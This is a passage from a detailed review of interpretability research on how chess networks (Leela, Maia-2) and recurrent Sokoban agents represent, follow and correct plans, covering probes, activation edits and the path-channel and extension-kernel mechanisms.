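Leela may still be aiming to win but choose a safe move because it has only weak evidence that the sacrifice works. Its low win estimates at the puzzle positions fit this explanation. The explanation is less convincing when the position already looks lost, because a safe move then protects little. In the f1 example, the value head gives a 96.0% chance of losing before the move, and in the three other forgotten puzzles the researchers describe, it gives between 72% and 81%. But across all forgotten puzzles, a draw is the most likely predicted result, so this objection applies to only some of them.

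The steering experiment does not settle the matter either, because it changed Leela's preference for certain kinds of move, not any outcome it might represent. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found how the network implements its preference for safety. Their Stockfish measures also only approximate whatever concepts Leela uses, and consider just one move at a time. Forgotten puzzles appear in several other Leela networks, but the causal tests cover only this one.

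### A network that imitates weaker players

Maia-2, a different chess network, shows a similar gap between what it represents and what it plays. It predicts the moves of human players and takes their rating as an input, so researchers can change its level of play without changing its weights. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines over a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, averaged about 96% accuracy at every rating.

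Jiao and colleagues then retrained only Maia-2's output layer, separately for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest rating band, its accuracy at finding the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the new output layers were trained only on activations from the highest rating. Without retraining, strengthening internal features linked to the relevant concept raised accuracy to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%. Much of the information needed for the better move must therefore be present even when Maia-2 plays like a beginner. They caution that this does not show where in the network the weaker play normally arises, or that using the same knowledge differently is its only cause.

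The rating does change some of the computation inside such networks. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) found that raising the rating from 700 to 2500 in Maia-3, a related network, made deeper attention heads matter more. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, the average depth of the heads' influence increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers in the eight-layer network.

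Maia-2's training rewarded it for reproducing beginners' mistakes, whereas Leela's training target would have favoured the moves that Leela rejects. The Maia-2 probes also test only for facts about the current board, so they don't show whether the network still represents future moves when it plays at a low rating.

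## Does the Sokoban agent make plans and follow them?

Leela learned from the choices of a search program, so its look-ahead may come from imitating that search. The Sokoban agents learned from rewards alone, with no search to imitate and no model of the game, so any planning they do must come from model-free training. They also have a memory that lasts from one move to the next, which lets researchers follow a plan as it develops.

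### Pushes that cannot be undone

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and open squares with four boxes and four targets. The agent moves one square up, down, left or right. When it moves into a box, it pushes the box one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way. It can't pull boxes. To solve the level, the agent must get every box onto a target within about 120 moves, and any box can go on any target.

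Because the player can't pull boxes, many mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, and a box at the mouth of a corridor can block access to everything behind it. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns an immediate reward but is often a mistake, because it can make the rest of the puzzle impossible. A good player has to consider where the other boxes will need to go before making the first push.

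### Three layers and three ticks

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the network these agents use, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). An LSTM is a network module with a memory and learned gates that control what it stores, erases and passes on. A ConvLSTM arranges that memory as a grid and updates it with convolutions, which the maze network also uses.

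The most closely studied version has three ConvLSTM layers with 32 channels each, laid out like the board. Each layer therefore remembers 32 numbers for every square, known as its cell state. Before each move, the network runs all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. If i_t is the encoded board at move t and s is the memory of all the layers, then

s_(t,0) = s_(t−1)

s_(t,n) = f(i_t, s_(t,n−1)) for n = 1, 2, 3

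The function f is one pass through the three layers. The network applies it once per tick for three ticks, so it makes nine layer updates per move. Within a tick, each layer passes its output to the layer above, and the top layer's output returns to the bottom layer at the next tick. After the third tick, the policy and value heads compute their outputs, and the memory carries over to the next move.

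Each convolution covers only 3×3 squares, so detailed information about one part of the board takes several updates to reach another. A shortcut also sends each channel's average and maximum to the whole board at once, but these summaries don't include where things are.

This design does not require the network to search or to store a plan. But it suits Sokoban unusually well, because the network has a place to store information about each square. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning in other architectures and in one other game, but their main results come from this version.

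### Planning judged from the outside

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. They argued that a planning agent should handle unfamiliar situations, learn from limited data and make good use of extra computation time.

The DRC did well on all three. After a billion moves of training, it solved 99% of levels it had never seen. A large convolutional network without memory solved 96%, and I2A, a network that simulates moves with an explicit learned model of the game, solved 84%. After training on only 10,000 levels, the DRC had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller DRC with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. The larger DRC had trained only on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by 3.5% on levels with seven. The smaller one lost 18.5%, and I2A had lost 34% in an earlier study.

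Guez and colleagues tested whether trained agents benefit from extra time by making them stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The agents then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. The board doesn't change while the agent stands still, so the improvement must come from the additional computation. An LSTM without the grid layout did not improve.

To select the medium levels, the researchers trained a small DRC whose memory they wiped before every move, and kept only the levels that it failed ten times in a row. Reacting to the current board tends not to be enough on these levels, so the 5% is not an estimate for Sokoban in general.

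Guez and colleagues ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. For many practical purposes, it probably shouldn't. But their tests can't show what the network computes during the extra ticks. It might spread simple warnings across the board, such as "this corridor must stay open", without representing any sequence of moves.

### A map of arrows

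Bush and colleagues looked for the plan inside a DRC that solves 97.3% of unseen levels. A Sokoban move affects only neighbouring squares, so they guessed that the network would store its future moves square by square. They defined two concepts, each of which labels every square as up, down, left, right or never.

- *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square.
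- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Suppose the agent is going to push a box right, right again, and then up onto a target. The box's current square has the push label "right", the next square also has "right", the one after that has "up", and the target has "never". Each label describes only what the agent has yet to do, so the labels change as the level proceeds. They also depend on what the agent actually does, so the researchers labelled the boards from each level after the agent had finished it.

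For each concept and layer, they trained a probe that receives only the 32 activations at one square. It computes a score for each label k,

l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a learned list of 32 numbers. The label with the highest score is the prediction. Five labels with 32 numbers each make 160 parameters. Such a probe is too simple to work out a route, and it has no access to the other squares through which the route would pass. The researchers trained it on 3,000 episodes and tested it on another 1,000. The control probes received the contents of the board instead.

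The agent never uses most squares again, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore report *F1* scores. For each label, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions that are correct with the share of the true cases that it finds, and it is high only if both are high. Averaging their scores over the five labels gives:

| What the probe receives | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
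|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| A 3×3 patch of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| One square of layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| One square of layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| One square of layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The first control is easy to beat, because one can predict almost nothing about a square's future from knowing that it is empty. The 3×3 control is fairer and scores twice as high. Giving the layer 3 probes a 3×3 patch of activations improves them much less, to 0.90 and 0.94, so the network has evidently gathered the relevant information about each square at that square.

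The probes' predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. The predictions often contain mistakes, mostly about how the agent will walk when it isn't pushing a box. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network mainly plans the boxes' routes and then fills in the agent's own movements.

Researchers also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of upcoming actions, such as "left, left, up, right". If it does, a probe should be able to read off the action for each of the next ten steps. Probes with 10,240 parameters, which were given a whole layer at once, did only slightly better than probes given the board.

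So the plan that these probes find is organized by square rather than by time. Following the arrows from a box's square still gives that box's pushes in order. But the arrows don't show which box to push first, which is often the difficult part of Sokoban. Each square also has only one arrow, so the plan can't show a second visit to a square until the first is over.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a similar map in another DRC, which they trained for 2 billion moves instead of 250 million. They tested their probes on hard levels, each of which an earlier full-sized DRC had failed ten times, and left out the first five steps, when the plan is still forming. The box probe identified at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, which is longer than the median solution to an ordinary training level (30 moves).

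The probe probably doesn't compute where the agent's habits will lead, since a linear probe confined to one square can compute very little. But the network might still forecast its own moves and never use the forecast, and only changing the map can rule that out.

### More ticks, better maps

If the network builds its plan step by step, the map should improve when the agent has more time. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The F1 scores for both concepts rose over these ticks in all three layers.

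These scores measure how well the map matches what the agent later does, not how good the plan is. A network that chose a bad route and followed it would score just as well. The result is more informative when combined with the finding that the agent also solves more levels after standing still.

Bush and colleagues tested the benefit of this extra time more directly with purpose-built levels. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at its far end. There is another target on the entrance square, with a second box right beside it. The agent could immediately push the second box onto the entrance target, but that would permanently block the corridor, so it has to move the box out of the way instead. There were 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. To solve at least half of them, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, and one, two and three steps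 of standing still when it was 6, 10 and 14 squares long, respectively.

In the paper's examples, the map first shows the agent pushing the box onto the entrance target. During the extra steps, a path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the planned push changes once the path reaches the entrance. This is what a planner working backwards would do. The timing alone is weaker evidence, because any network that passes information from square to square would need more time for a longer corridor.

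Extra thinking time helps the agent only up to a point. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six steps of standing still raised their agent's success rate by 4.7%, and that more than 16 made it slightly worse. They also tested the agent on boards larger than any in training. The network's normal output layers accept only one board size, so they replaced those layers with a simple readout built from probes for the next action. The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10×10 in both dimensions. On boards where a path winds back and forth between the boxes and the targets, it succeeded up to 15×15 and failed on every larger one, no matter how much thinking time it got.

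### An agent that walks in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that, near the start of a level, their agent sometimes walked in a loop and returned to the same square without touching a box. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1, so training should have discouraged looping unless it was useful. They suggest that looping gives the network time to finish its plan before it makes a push it can't undo.

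They recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium levels, and most began within the first five steps. The other evidence comes from several experiments:

- On hard levels, the box map had an F1 score of 51% when a loop began, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes where the agent was not looping. It then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60.
- Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops.
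- When the agent was about to walk a loop, the researchers made it stand still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more.
- They retrained the network with an added option to stand still at a lower cost than moving. The cheaper standing still was, the more often the agent did it, while the total time it spent in loops or standing still stayed about the same.

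The substitution experiment is the most convincing evidence. If the agent behaves the same way afterwards whether it walked or waited, then walking contributed little besides time. The faster improvement during loops is weaker evidence, since a map that starts out worse has more room to improve.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the loops deliberate, which may be too strong. An agent with an unfinished plan might have no clear preference among its moves and wander until it forms one. Its loops would also come early, start when its maps are poor and disappear after a pause, and training would favour standing still over wandering if standing still carried a smaller penalty. The researchers trained a probe to detect when the agent was in a loop, but its F1 was only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes, so there is little sign that the network represents being in a loop. The experiments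 show that the agent delays while its plan is incomplete and benefits from the delay, but not that any part of the network decides to wait.

### Sending the agent the long way round

To find out whether the agent follows the map, Bush and colleagues edited it. The same lists of numbers that the probe uses to recognise a label can also write that label into the network. To mark square (x, y) with label k, they changed its activations to

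g′ = g + w_k

In one set of levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can get there by a short path or a long one. Without intervention, it takes the short path. The researchers added the "never" vector at the squares of the short path at every step of the episode. They also added one directional arrow on the first square of the long path, but only until the agent stepped onto that square. They did not edit the rest of the long path.

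In the paper's example, the map decoded after four steps shows the agent's route following the long path, including squares that the edit had not marked. The network had filled in the rest of the new route, so the edit did more than push the agent in one direction at the first junction. The agent followed the new route and solved the level.

A second set of levels tests the routes of boxes. Three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along a short route or a long one. The researchers marked the short route with "never" for boxes and placed one arrow on the box's starting square. Each set has 25 designs in eight orientations, or 200 levels. An edit counts as successful only if the agent solves the level by the longer route. For comparison, the researchers repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size:

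| Layer edited | Agent route | Agent route, random vectors | Box route | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 80.6% success rate for box routes is better evidence than the 98.8% for agent routes. Random vectors sent the agent the long way in 27.8% of the layer 3 trials, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points across the five random sets. For the spread to be that large, at least one set must have worked in more than 60% of levels. Disturbing the activations along the short path can apparently be enough to keep the agent off it, whatever the disturbance represents. Random vectors almost never redirected a box in layer 3, so the content of the edit must matter for box routes.

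In another variation, the researchers left out the "never" marks and used only the arrows. Success fell for both kinds of route, but much more for the agent's. This is further evidence that much of the effect on the agent's route comes from closing the short path. For boxes, arrows along the new route have more effect by themselves.

Edits can also help the agent. Bush and colleagues built 200 more levels with a blockable corridor, and the agent solved none of them without extra time. They placed a single arrow either on the corridor's entrance, showing the agent walking in, or on the nearby box, showing it moving out of the way. With one arrow in the right layer, the agent solved levels that it otherwise needed extra time to work out. The entrance arrow worked well in layer 2, where the box arrow did no better than random vectors, but the box arrow was more successful than the entrance arrow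 in layer 3. The edit gives the agent the result that the backward-growing path would have reached, and the agent then acts on it.

### A harder test on harder levels

Handmade levels with two clear routes are a favourable setting. Taufeeque and colleagues edited their own agent's map at about 24,000 points on hard levels from the standard collection. They raised the probe's score for the chosen direction to a fixed value, set its scores for the other labels to zero, and checked whether the box or the agent moved in that direction.

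Edits to box directions worked in 49.3% of cases, and edits to agent directions in only 7.1%. The second figure is far below the 98.8% of Bush and colleagues, but the two tests require different changes. When two paths lead to the same boxes, the agent can switch paths without changing what it does with the boxes. On a hard level, the agent's path depends mostly on which box it is about to push and from which side, so a new walking direction usually conflicts with the rest of the plan. This fits the suspicion that box routes take priority over agent routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same priority in small test levels, where agent arrows determined the path only if the box plan left the choice open.

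Many of the failed box edits would have caused an obvious deadlock, for example by pushing a box against a wall when its target was elsewhere. The researchers therefore also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked without causing such a deadlock. On this more generous measure, which allows three attempts, the success rate rose to 82.5%. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually abandoned the imposed route and formed a better one.

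That resistance could mean that the network checks the consequences of a proposed push. Taufeeque and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. They edited only the square that the box or agent currently occupied, so the surrounding squares still held the old plan and may have overridden the new arrow.

### When the map appears in training

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of their network every million moves for the first 50 million of training. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it could solve only if it first stood still for five steps. The extra steps helped reliably only once probes could read the two concepts well from the last layer, and the number of levels gained was strongly correlated with how well the probes read the concepts.

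One would expect this if the agent uses the extra time to improve the map. But a network learns many things at once early in training, so any two abilities will tend to improve together. Without the editing experiments, the correlation would be weak evidence that one ability depends on the other.

### Forming, following and evaluating

There is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them, which are two of Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning. Simple probes can decode connected routes long before the agent follows them, and changing those routes changes what the agent does for the rest of the level.

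The remaining condition is that the agent evaluates its plans, and the evidence for this is mainly pictures. In one handmade level, the map first shows a box going down a corridor to the central target. That route is short but impossible, because the box would fill the corridor and the agent could never get to its other side. A few ticks later, the map shows a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another level, the map at first shows two boxes going to the same target. One of them can't reach any other target, and within two more ticks the map shows the other box going elsewhere.

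Bush and colleagues show five examples of each kind and describe this evidence as qualitative. They designed the levels to make the maps easy to read, and they don't report how often the network corrects a bad route or leaves one in place. A simpler possible explanation is that the first arrows are a rough guess based on nearby squares, and the network overwrites these arrows as information arrives from farther away. In that case, the map would change from a bad route to a good one without the network ever predicting what the bad route would lead to.

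Changing the walls in the middle of a level is a somewhat better test. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the map changed to show a way around it in all five of their examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the map changed to the shorter route in only three of five. They conjecture that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching for better ones. If so, it may check whether a route works without comparing it with the alternatives, although ten examples are too few to establish this.

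Taufeeque and colleagues looked for evidence that their agent compares plans and didn't find any. The agent's map sometimes shows one route for a box and later another, but they saw no sign that it holds several complete plans at once or gives each a separate value. They trained probes to read the network's value estimate from individual squares, but when they checked the readings by eye, they saw no pattern of differences between possible routes. The time the agent needed for a level was also unrelated to the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve it. They conclude that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value, but their confidence is low because it might compare plans in a way their probes would miss. There is firmer evidence that the agent corrects its plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*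 (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism in the network's weights that erases the last steps of a route when it runs into an obstacle.

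## How does the Sokoban network build and correct a plan?

The probes show that the Sokoban agent's activations contain a plan, but finding out how the network produces it requires studying the weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting learned search* for the network they had earlier probed, which has about 1.3 million parameters. The revised version appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Their explanation is partial, but more complete than any so far for Leela or the maze solver.

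### Fifty-nine channels of arrows

The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers and sorted them by what their activations seem to mark:

| Group | Channels | What the activations mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one given direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one given direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
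| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | The agent's next move |
| Next action, across the board | 4 | The same move, repeated on every square |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups, 59 channels in total, are called the *path channels*. In a box-right channel, for example, a strong activation on a square means a box on that square will later move right. The arrows that the earlier probes decoded came from these channels.

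To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from simple facts about each square. For the box-movement channels, predictions using only facts about the current board, such as whether a square holds a box, had an average correlation of 0.21 with the actual activations. Adding the agent's and boxes' later moves raised this to 0.66. For the unlabelled channels, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.40, not far below the 0.48 for the combined path channels. Some unlabelled channels therefore seem to carry information about future moves too, and the boundary between the groups is not sharp.

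### Two pushes from one square

The probes' map has only one arrow per square, but the network can represent two boxes leaving the same square in different directions at different times, because it has two kinds of path channel. *Short-term* channels are best at predicting roughly the next ten moves, while *long-term* channels are better at predicting later ones. If one box will leave a square to the right and another will later leave it downwards, a short-term right channel marks the square for the first box and a long-term down channel marks it for the second, well before either box arrives.

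After the first box has gone, the mark for the second has to move into a short-term channel. The researchers traced how this happens. A layer computes each of its outputs, h, from

c_n = f · c_(n−1) + i · j

h_n = o · tanh(c_n)

Here n counts the ticks and c is the cell state, the layer's stored memory. The layer recalculates the gates f, i, j and o at every tick from nearby activations. Gate j is always between 0 and 1, so it sets what fraction of a signal passes through.

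The long-term down channel contributes to o at every tick. But while the first box still has to go right, the short-term right channel keeps j close to zero. This keeps c, and therefore h, small whatever the value of o. Once the push to the right is over, its mark disappears and j rises. The downward push then appears in the short-term channel.

The network carries most of its plan forward in the outputs h, which feed back into each layer at the next tick. Replacing the cell state with its average value at the start of every move reduced the solve rate by only 21%.

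### Paths that grow from both ends

Bush and colleagues noticed that paths in their decoded maps seemed to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. (In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI research agents the same question and a trained Sokoban agent. The team recovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' findings but missed this one.) Taufeeque and colleagues found the cause in the network's *kernels*. A kernel is a small table of weights that determines how much a channel's activation on one square adds to the same or another channel on the surrounding squares.

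The kernels of the encoder, the part of the network that reads the board, act first. In the box-movement channels, they respond to objects a few squares away. A box produces activations on the squares ahead of it in the channel's direction, and a target produces them on the squares leading up to it. After one tick, the map already contains short path segments leading away from boxes and toward targets.

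*Plan extension kernels* then lengthen these pieces. In a right channel, a forward kernel copies an activation one square to the right, and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left. Other kernels add turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to continue straight until something stops it.

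The kernels would extend paths past targets and through walls without a stopping signal. The encoder and the channels that mark objects provide this signal by adding negative values on those squares, which cancel the activation that spreads there.

The extension kernels encode the fact that a box pushed right ends up one square further right. The agent must have learned this from rewards. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the kernels as part of a learned *transition model*, a model of how each action changes the world. This model is narrow because the network treats each box separately and has no single representation of what the whole board will look like after a push.

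The clear pattern of forward and backward copying is also an average over many kernels. When the researchers plotted the individual kernels that link box-down channels to one another, many had the expected pattern but most did not. The kernels therefore extend paths collectively, and the description does not fit every one of them.

### A corridor, tick by tick

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two ends of a path meet. A box is on square 1 of a straight corridor, and a target is on square 8. The agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 7, so only the box-right channel matters.

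Suppose the encoder puts an activation of 1 on square 1, where the box is, and another on square 7, next to the target. At each tick, a forward signal from the box moves one square right and a backward signal from the target moves one square left. Each signal keeps 80% of its strength with each move. A square's activation is the sum of the signals that have reached it.

| Tick | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
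|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.02 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1.26 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.26 |

The ends meet on square 4 at the fourth tick. Each signal then continues along the other's part of the path, and by the seventh tick every square is above 1. A path that grew only from the box would be at 0.51 on square 4 and 0.26 on square 7. A connected path is therefore stronger than an unconnected one, although nothing in this simple system checks whether the path is complete.

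The real network spreads its plan over several channels and three layers, and limits large activations with functions such as tanh. It also starts with longer pieces of path and can extend them by more than one square per tick, because each tick updates all three layers.

### When two directions compete

A box can often reach a target by more than one route. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both appeared in the map almost immediately, with similar activations on the box's square. Within about two moves, only the route that began with "down" was left.

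The kernels that link short-term channels for different directions have mostly negative weights, so a strong "down" on a square weakens "right" on the same square. The weaker "right" then suppresses "down" less, and "down" grows stronger until it is the only direction left. The researchers call this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. "Down" won in this case only because down channels reinforce themselves slightly more than right channels do. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels aren't part of this competition, so a push planned for later can stay active on a square that the plan uses for something else first.

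Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of search in the 2024 probe study. The level with two routes comes closer to search, because the map holds both routes for a few ticks before an identified mechanism selects one. But these are two routes for one box, not two solutions to the level, and the network compares only the strengths of activations. Whether those strengths reflect how good a route is is a separate question. The paper was first titled *Interpreting learned search*, but the revised version more cautiously calls the method a "planning-like algorithm".

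### Backing out of a dead end

The same extension kernels also let the network abandon a path that has run into a wall. In this version of the simplified corridor, there is a wall on square 5, and a second passage crosses the corridor at square 2. The path from the box runs along squares 1 to 4 with activations of 1.00, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.51. The box could also turn upward at square 2, but turns start out weaker. If the up channel has an activation of only 0.50 there, the right channel wins with 0.80.

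The wall now puts a value of −1 on square 5. The backward kernel carries this value to the left, again keeping 80% of it per square, which adds −0.80 on square 4, −0.64 on square 3 and −0.51 on square 2. The activations on those squares become −0.29, 0 and 0.29, so the end of the path has disappeared. On square 2, "up" now has the higher activation, at 0.50 compared with 0.29.

Taufeeque and colleagues observed this process in a 20×20 level, where the path that failed was growing backwards from the target. At a junction, the path could continue straight up or turn. It went straight because the weights for doing so are larger, and this suppressed the turn. It then met a wall, turned, and ran into a second wall. Strong negative activations appeared there and travelled back along the path, carried by the forward kernels because the path itself had grown backwards. At the junction, the activation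 for going straight weakened and the suppressed turn became active. Within twelve ticks, the path had taken the turn and joined the one growing from the box.

To test whether the negative values caused the correction, the researchers made them positive near the second wall and changed nothing else. The network then continued its plan straight through the wall instead of backing out. The conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, describe this as making the agent "ignore the wall", though the experiment shows this only for the plan, since the game would still stop the agent and the box.

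This is much better evidence of self-correction than the pictures of changing maps that Bush and colleagues relied on, because the researchers identified the signal that erases the path and showed what happens without it. But a wall is the simplest kind of obstacle, and a signal that starts where a path hits one would not by itself detect that a box will cut the agent off from part of the board, or that another box needs the same target.

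*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an earlier experiment from the same line of research, describes a simpler version of this process. Its network learned from solved examples to draw the path between two points in a maze. It seems to mark the two points with positive values and the dead ends with negative ones, and to spread both along the corridors. A junction gets a value only after all but one of its branches have one. If those branches are all negative, the junction becomes negative too, and eventually only the correct path is left. This explanation comes from looking at the network's output over 40 rounds, without any edits to test it. The method works only in mazes without loops, where there is a single path. A Sokoban level usually has several, so the Sokoban network needs a way to choose between them as well as to eliminate dead ends.

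### From the map to the next move

The box channels encode where boxes should go, but the agent has to walk to the right place to push them. To push a box down, it must stand on the square above the box. The network therefore copies the box plan into the agent channels with a shift. One agent-down channel, for example, takes its activations from a box-down channel and moves them one square up. The agent channels then use their own extension kernels to connect the agent's current square to the start of the push.

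This order helps explain why box routes took priority over agent routes in the probe experiments.

Four more channels, one for each direction, then pick out the next move. They combine the box and agent channels, partly by subtracting one from the other, with a signal that marks the agent's position. This produces a strong activation on the agent's square in the channel for the next move. Another four channels spread this activation across the whole board, and the output layers convert it into an action.

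After the agent moves, the encoder detects the new positions of the agent and the boxes and adds values there with the opposite sign to the plan's. This removes the arrow the agent has just followed. The plan therefore gets shorter as the agent carries it out, and the network doesn't need to rebuild it after each move.

### What happens when the channels lose their memory

If the path channels hold the plan and build it up over many ticks, the network should play much worse when those channels cannot keep their earlier contents. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on medium levels. At each move, they replaced the activations of a group of channels with those the network would have computed from the previous board if it had started with an empty memory. The group could still respond to the board and compute for three ticks, but it lost all older information.

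Removing the memory of all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. Removing memory from more channels would normally do more damage, so the researchers also tested a random set of 37 path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

The size-matched comparison is the useful one, and the difference is large. The difference is less surprising given what the other channels contain. Eight of them mark objects visible on the board, and another eight hold the next move, which the network recomputes each time, so none of these should need a long memory. The experiment confirms that the path channels depend on earlier computation, but it doesn't show that they retain a plan. The evidence for that comes from the labels and from edits.

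### Editing channels and editing probes

The researchers next edited individual channels at 10,000 points in play, using their labels to make the agent take a different action. An edit counted as successful if the agent could be redirected to any of the alternative actions. The 2024 probe study had used a similar measure:

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, across the board | 99.7% |
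| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box directions, using the probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent directions, using the probe | 20.7% |

The two figures near the top confirm that the next-action channels control the output, but editing them is close to editing the output. The result for the box-movement channels is more informative about planning, because those channels affect the agent's move only through several later steps. The agent-movement channels have a lower score partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the score also includes cases where it is.

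Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the earlier probes combined information from many of these channels. This probably accounts for the probes' lower scores. A probe is trained to predict moves, so it can give weight to any channel whose activations correlate with a move, including channels that do little to cause it. An edit based on the probe then partly changes the wrong channels.

The improvement is clear for the agent's directions, from 20.7% to 53.2%, but for boxes it is only 3.8 percentage points, and the margins of error overlap. Some of the difference may be because the probe tests used hard levels, whereas most of the newer experiments used medium ones. The scoring is also lenient for both methods, since one success among the alternatives is enough.

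### Four more networks

To check whether their findings were an accident of one network's training, Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks of the same type from different random starting weights. They identified path channels automatically, accepting a channel if its activations separated squares with a given future move from squares without it in at least 95% of comparisons. On the original network, this method matched the researchers' own labels for box and agent channels with an F1 score of only 73.7%.

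Each new network had between 21 and 28 box channels and between 6 and 8 agent channels. All four networks had both short-term and long-term channels, and their average kernels extended paths forwards and backwards. Most of the networks also showed the winner-takes-all pattern clearly. It therefore seems that networks of this design usually learn this mechanism from Sokoban. The replication did not test other designs, which may not favour a square-by-square plan as this one does.

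The researchers also checked when the winner-takes-all pattern appeared in the original network's training. They measured it as

W = (self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and "cross" is the average weight to channels for other directions. W changed from −1 to +1 by about 19 million moves, less than 1% of the way through training.

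The change was more gradual than it looks, because W equals +1 whenever "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, however small they are. The pattern first had the right signs at 19 million moves, but it may not have become strong enough to settle a choice until later. The weights kept growing long afterwards, to a size of about 0.5 for "self" and 0.2 for "cross".

### Stronger kernels for larger boards

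The mechanism also explains why the agent failed on winding boards larger than 15×15. Taufeeque and colleagues found that path activations fade as a path gets longer, and that paths rarely extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. The network was trained only on 10×10 boards, where stronger kernels were unnecessary.

If fading is the problem, stronger kernels should help. The researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by a constant, with no further training. The network then solved winding levels up to 25×25. It also solved the dead-end level at 40×40, though it had previously failed that level at 30×30 and above.

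The paper is inconsistent about the size of the constant. Its main text gives a factor of 1.4 for the 40×40 level, but its appendix says that 1.2 was enough and shows a network scaled by 1.4 getting stuck in a loop, with activations that change chaotically. The simplified corridor suggests why a larger factor could be harmful. In that corridor, a signal that keeps 80% of its strength per square falls to 3.5% after 15 squares. A factor of 1.2 raises the rate to 96% per square, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. A factor of 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the signal and any mistakes grow as they travel.

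This is a good test of the explanation, because the researchers identified a cause, changed it and got an improvement on boards four times as wide as those in training. But the explanation doesn't fully account for why scaling only the kernels of the path channels, which are supposed to hold the plan, worked less well than scaling all the weights that maintain the hidden state. Some other channels may help to sustain long paths in ways the researchers have not identified.

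### The missing parts

The 21 unlabelled channels are the most obvious gap. The paper's list of channels describes them as "not very useful", but its main text says their activations are sometimes important and seem to matter on harder levels. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that these channels affect the agent's move only through the short-term path channels, because several of those predict the next move almost perfectly. That inference is not secure, because a channel can predict a move very well without being the only route by which other channels influence the move.

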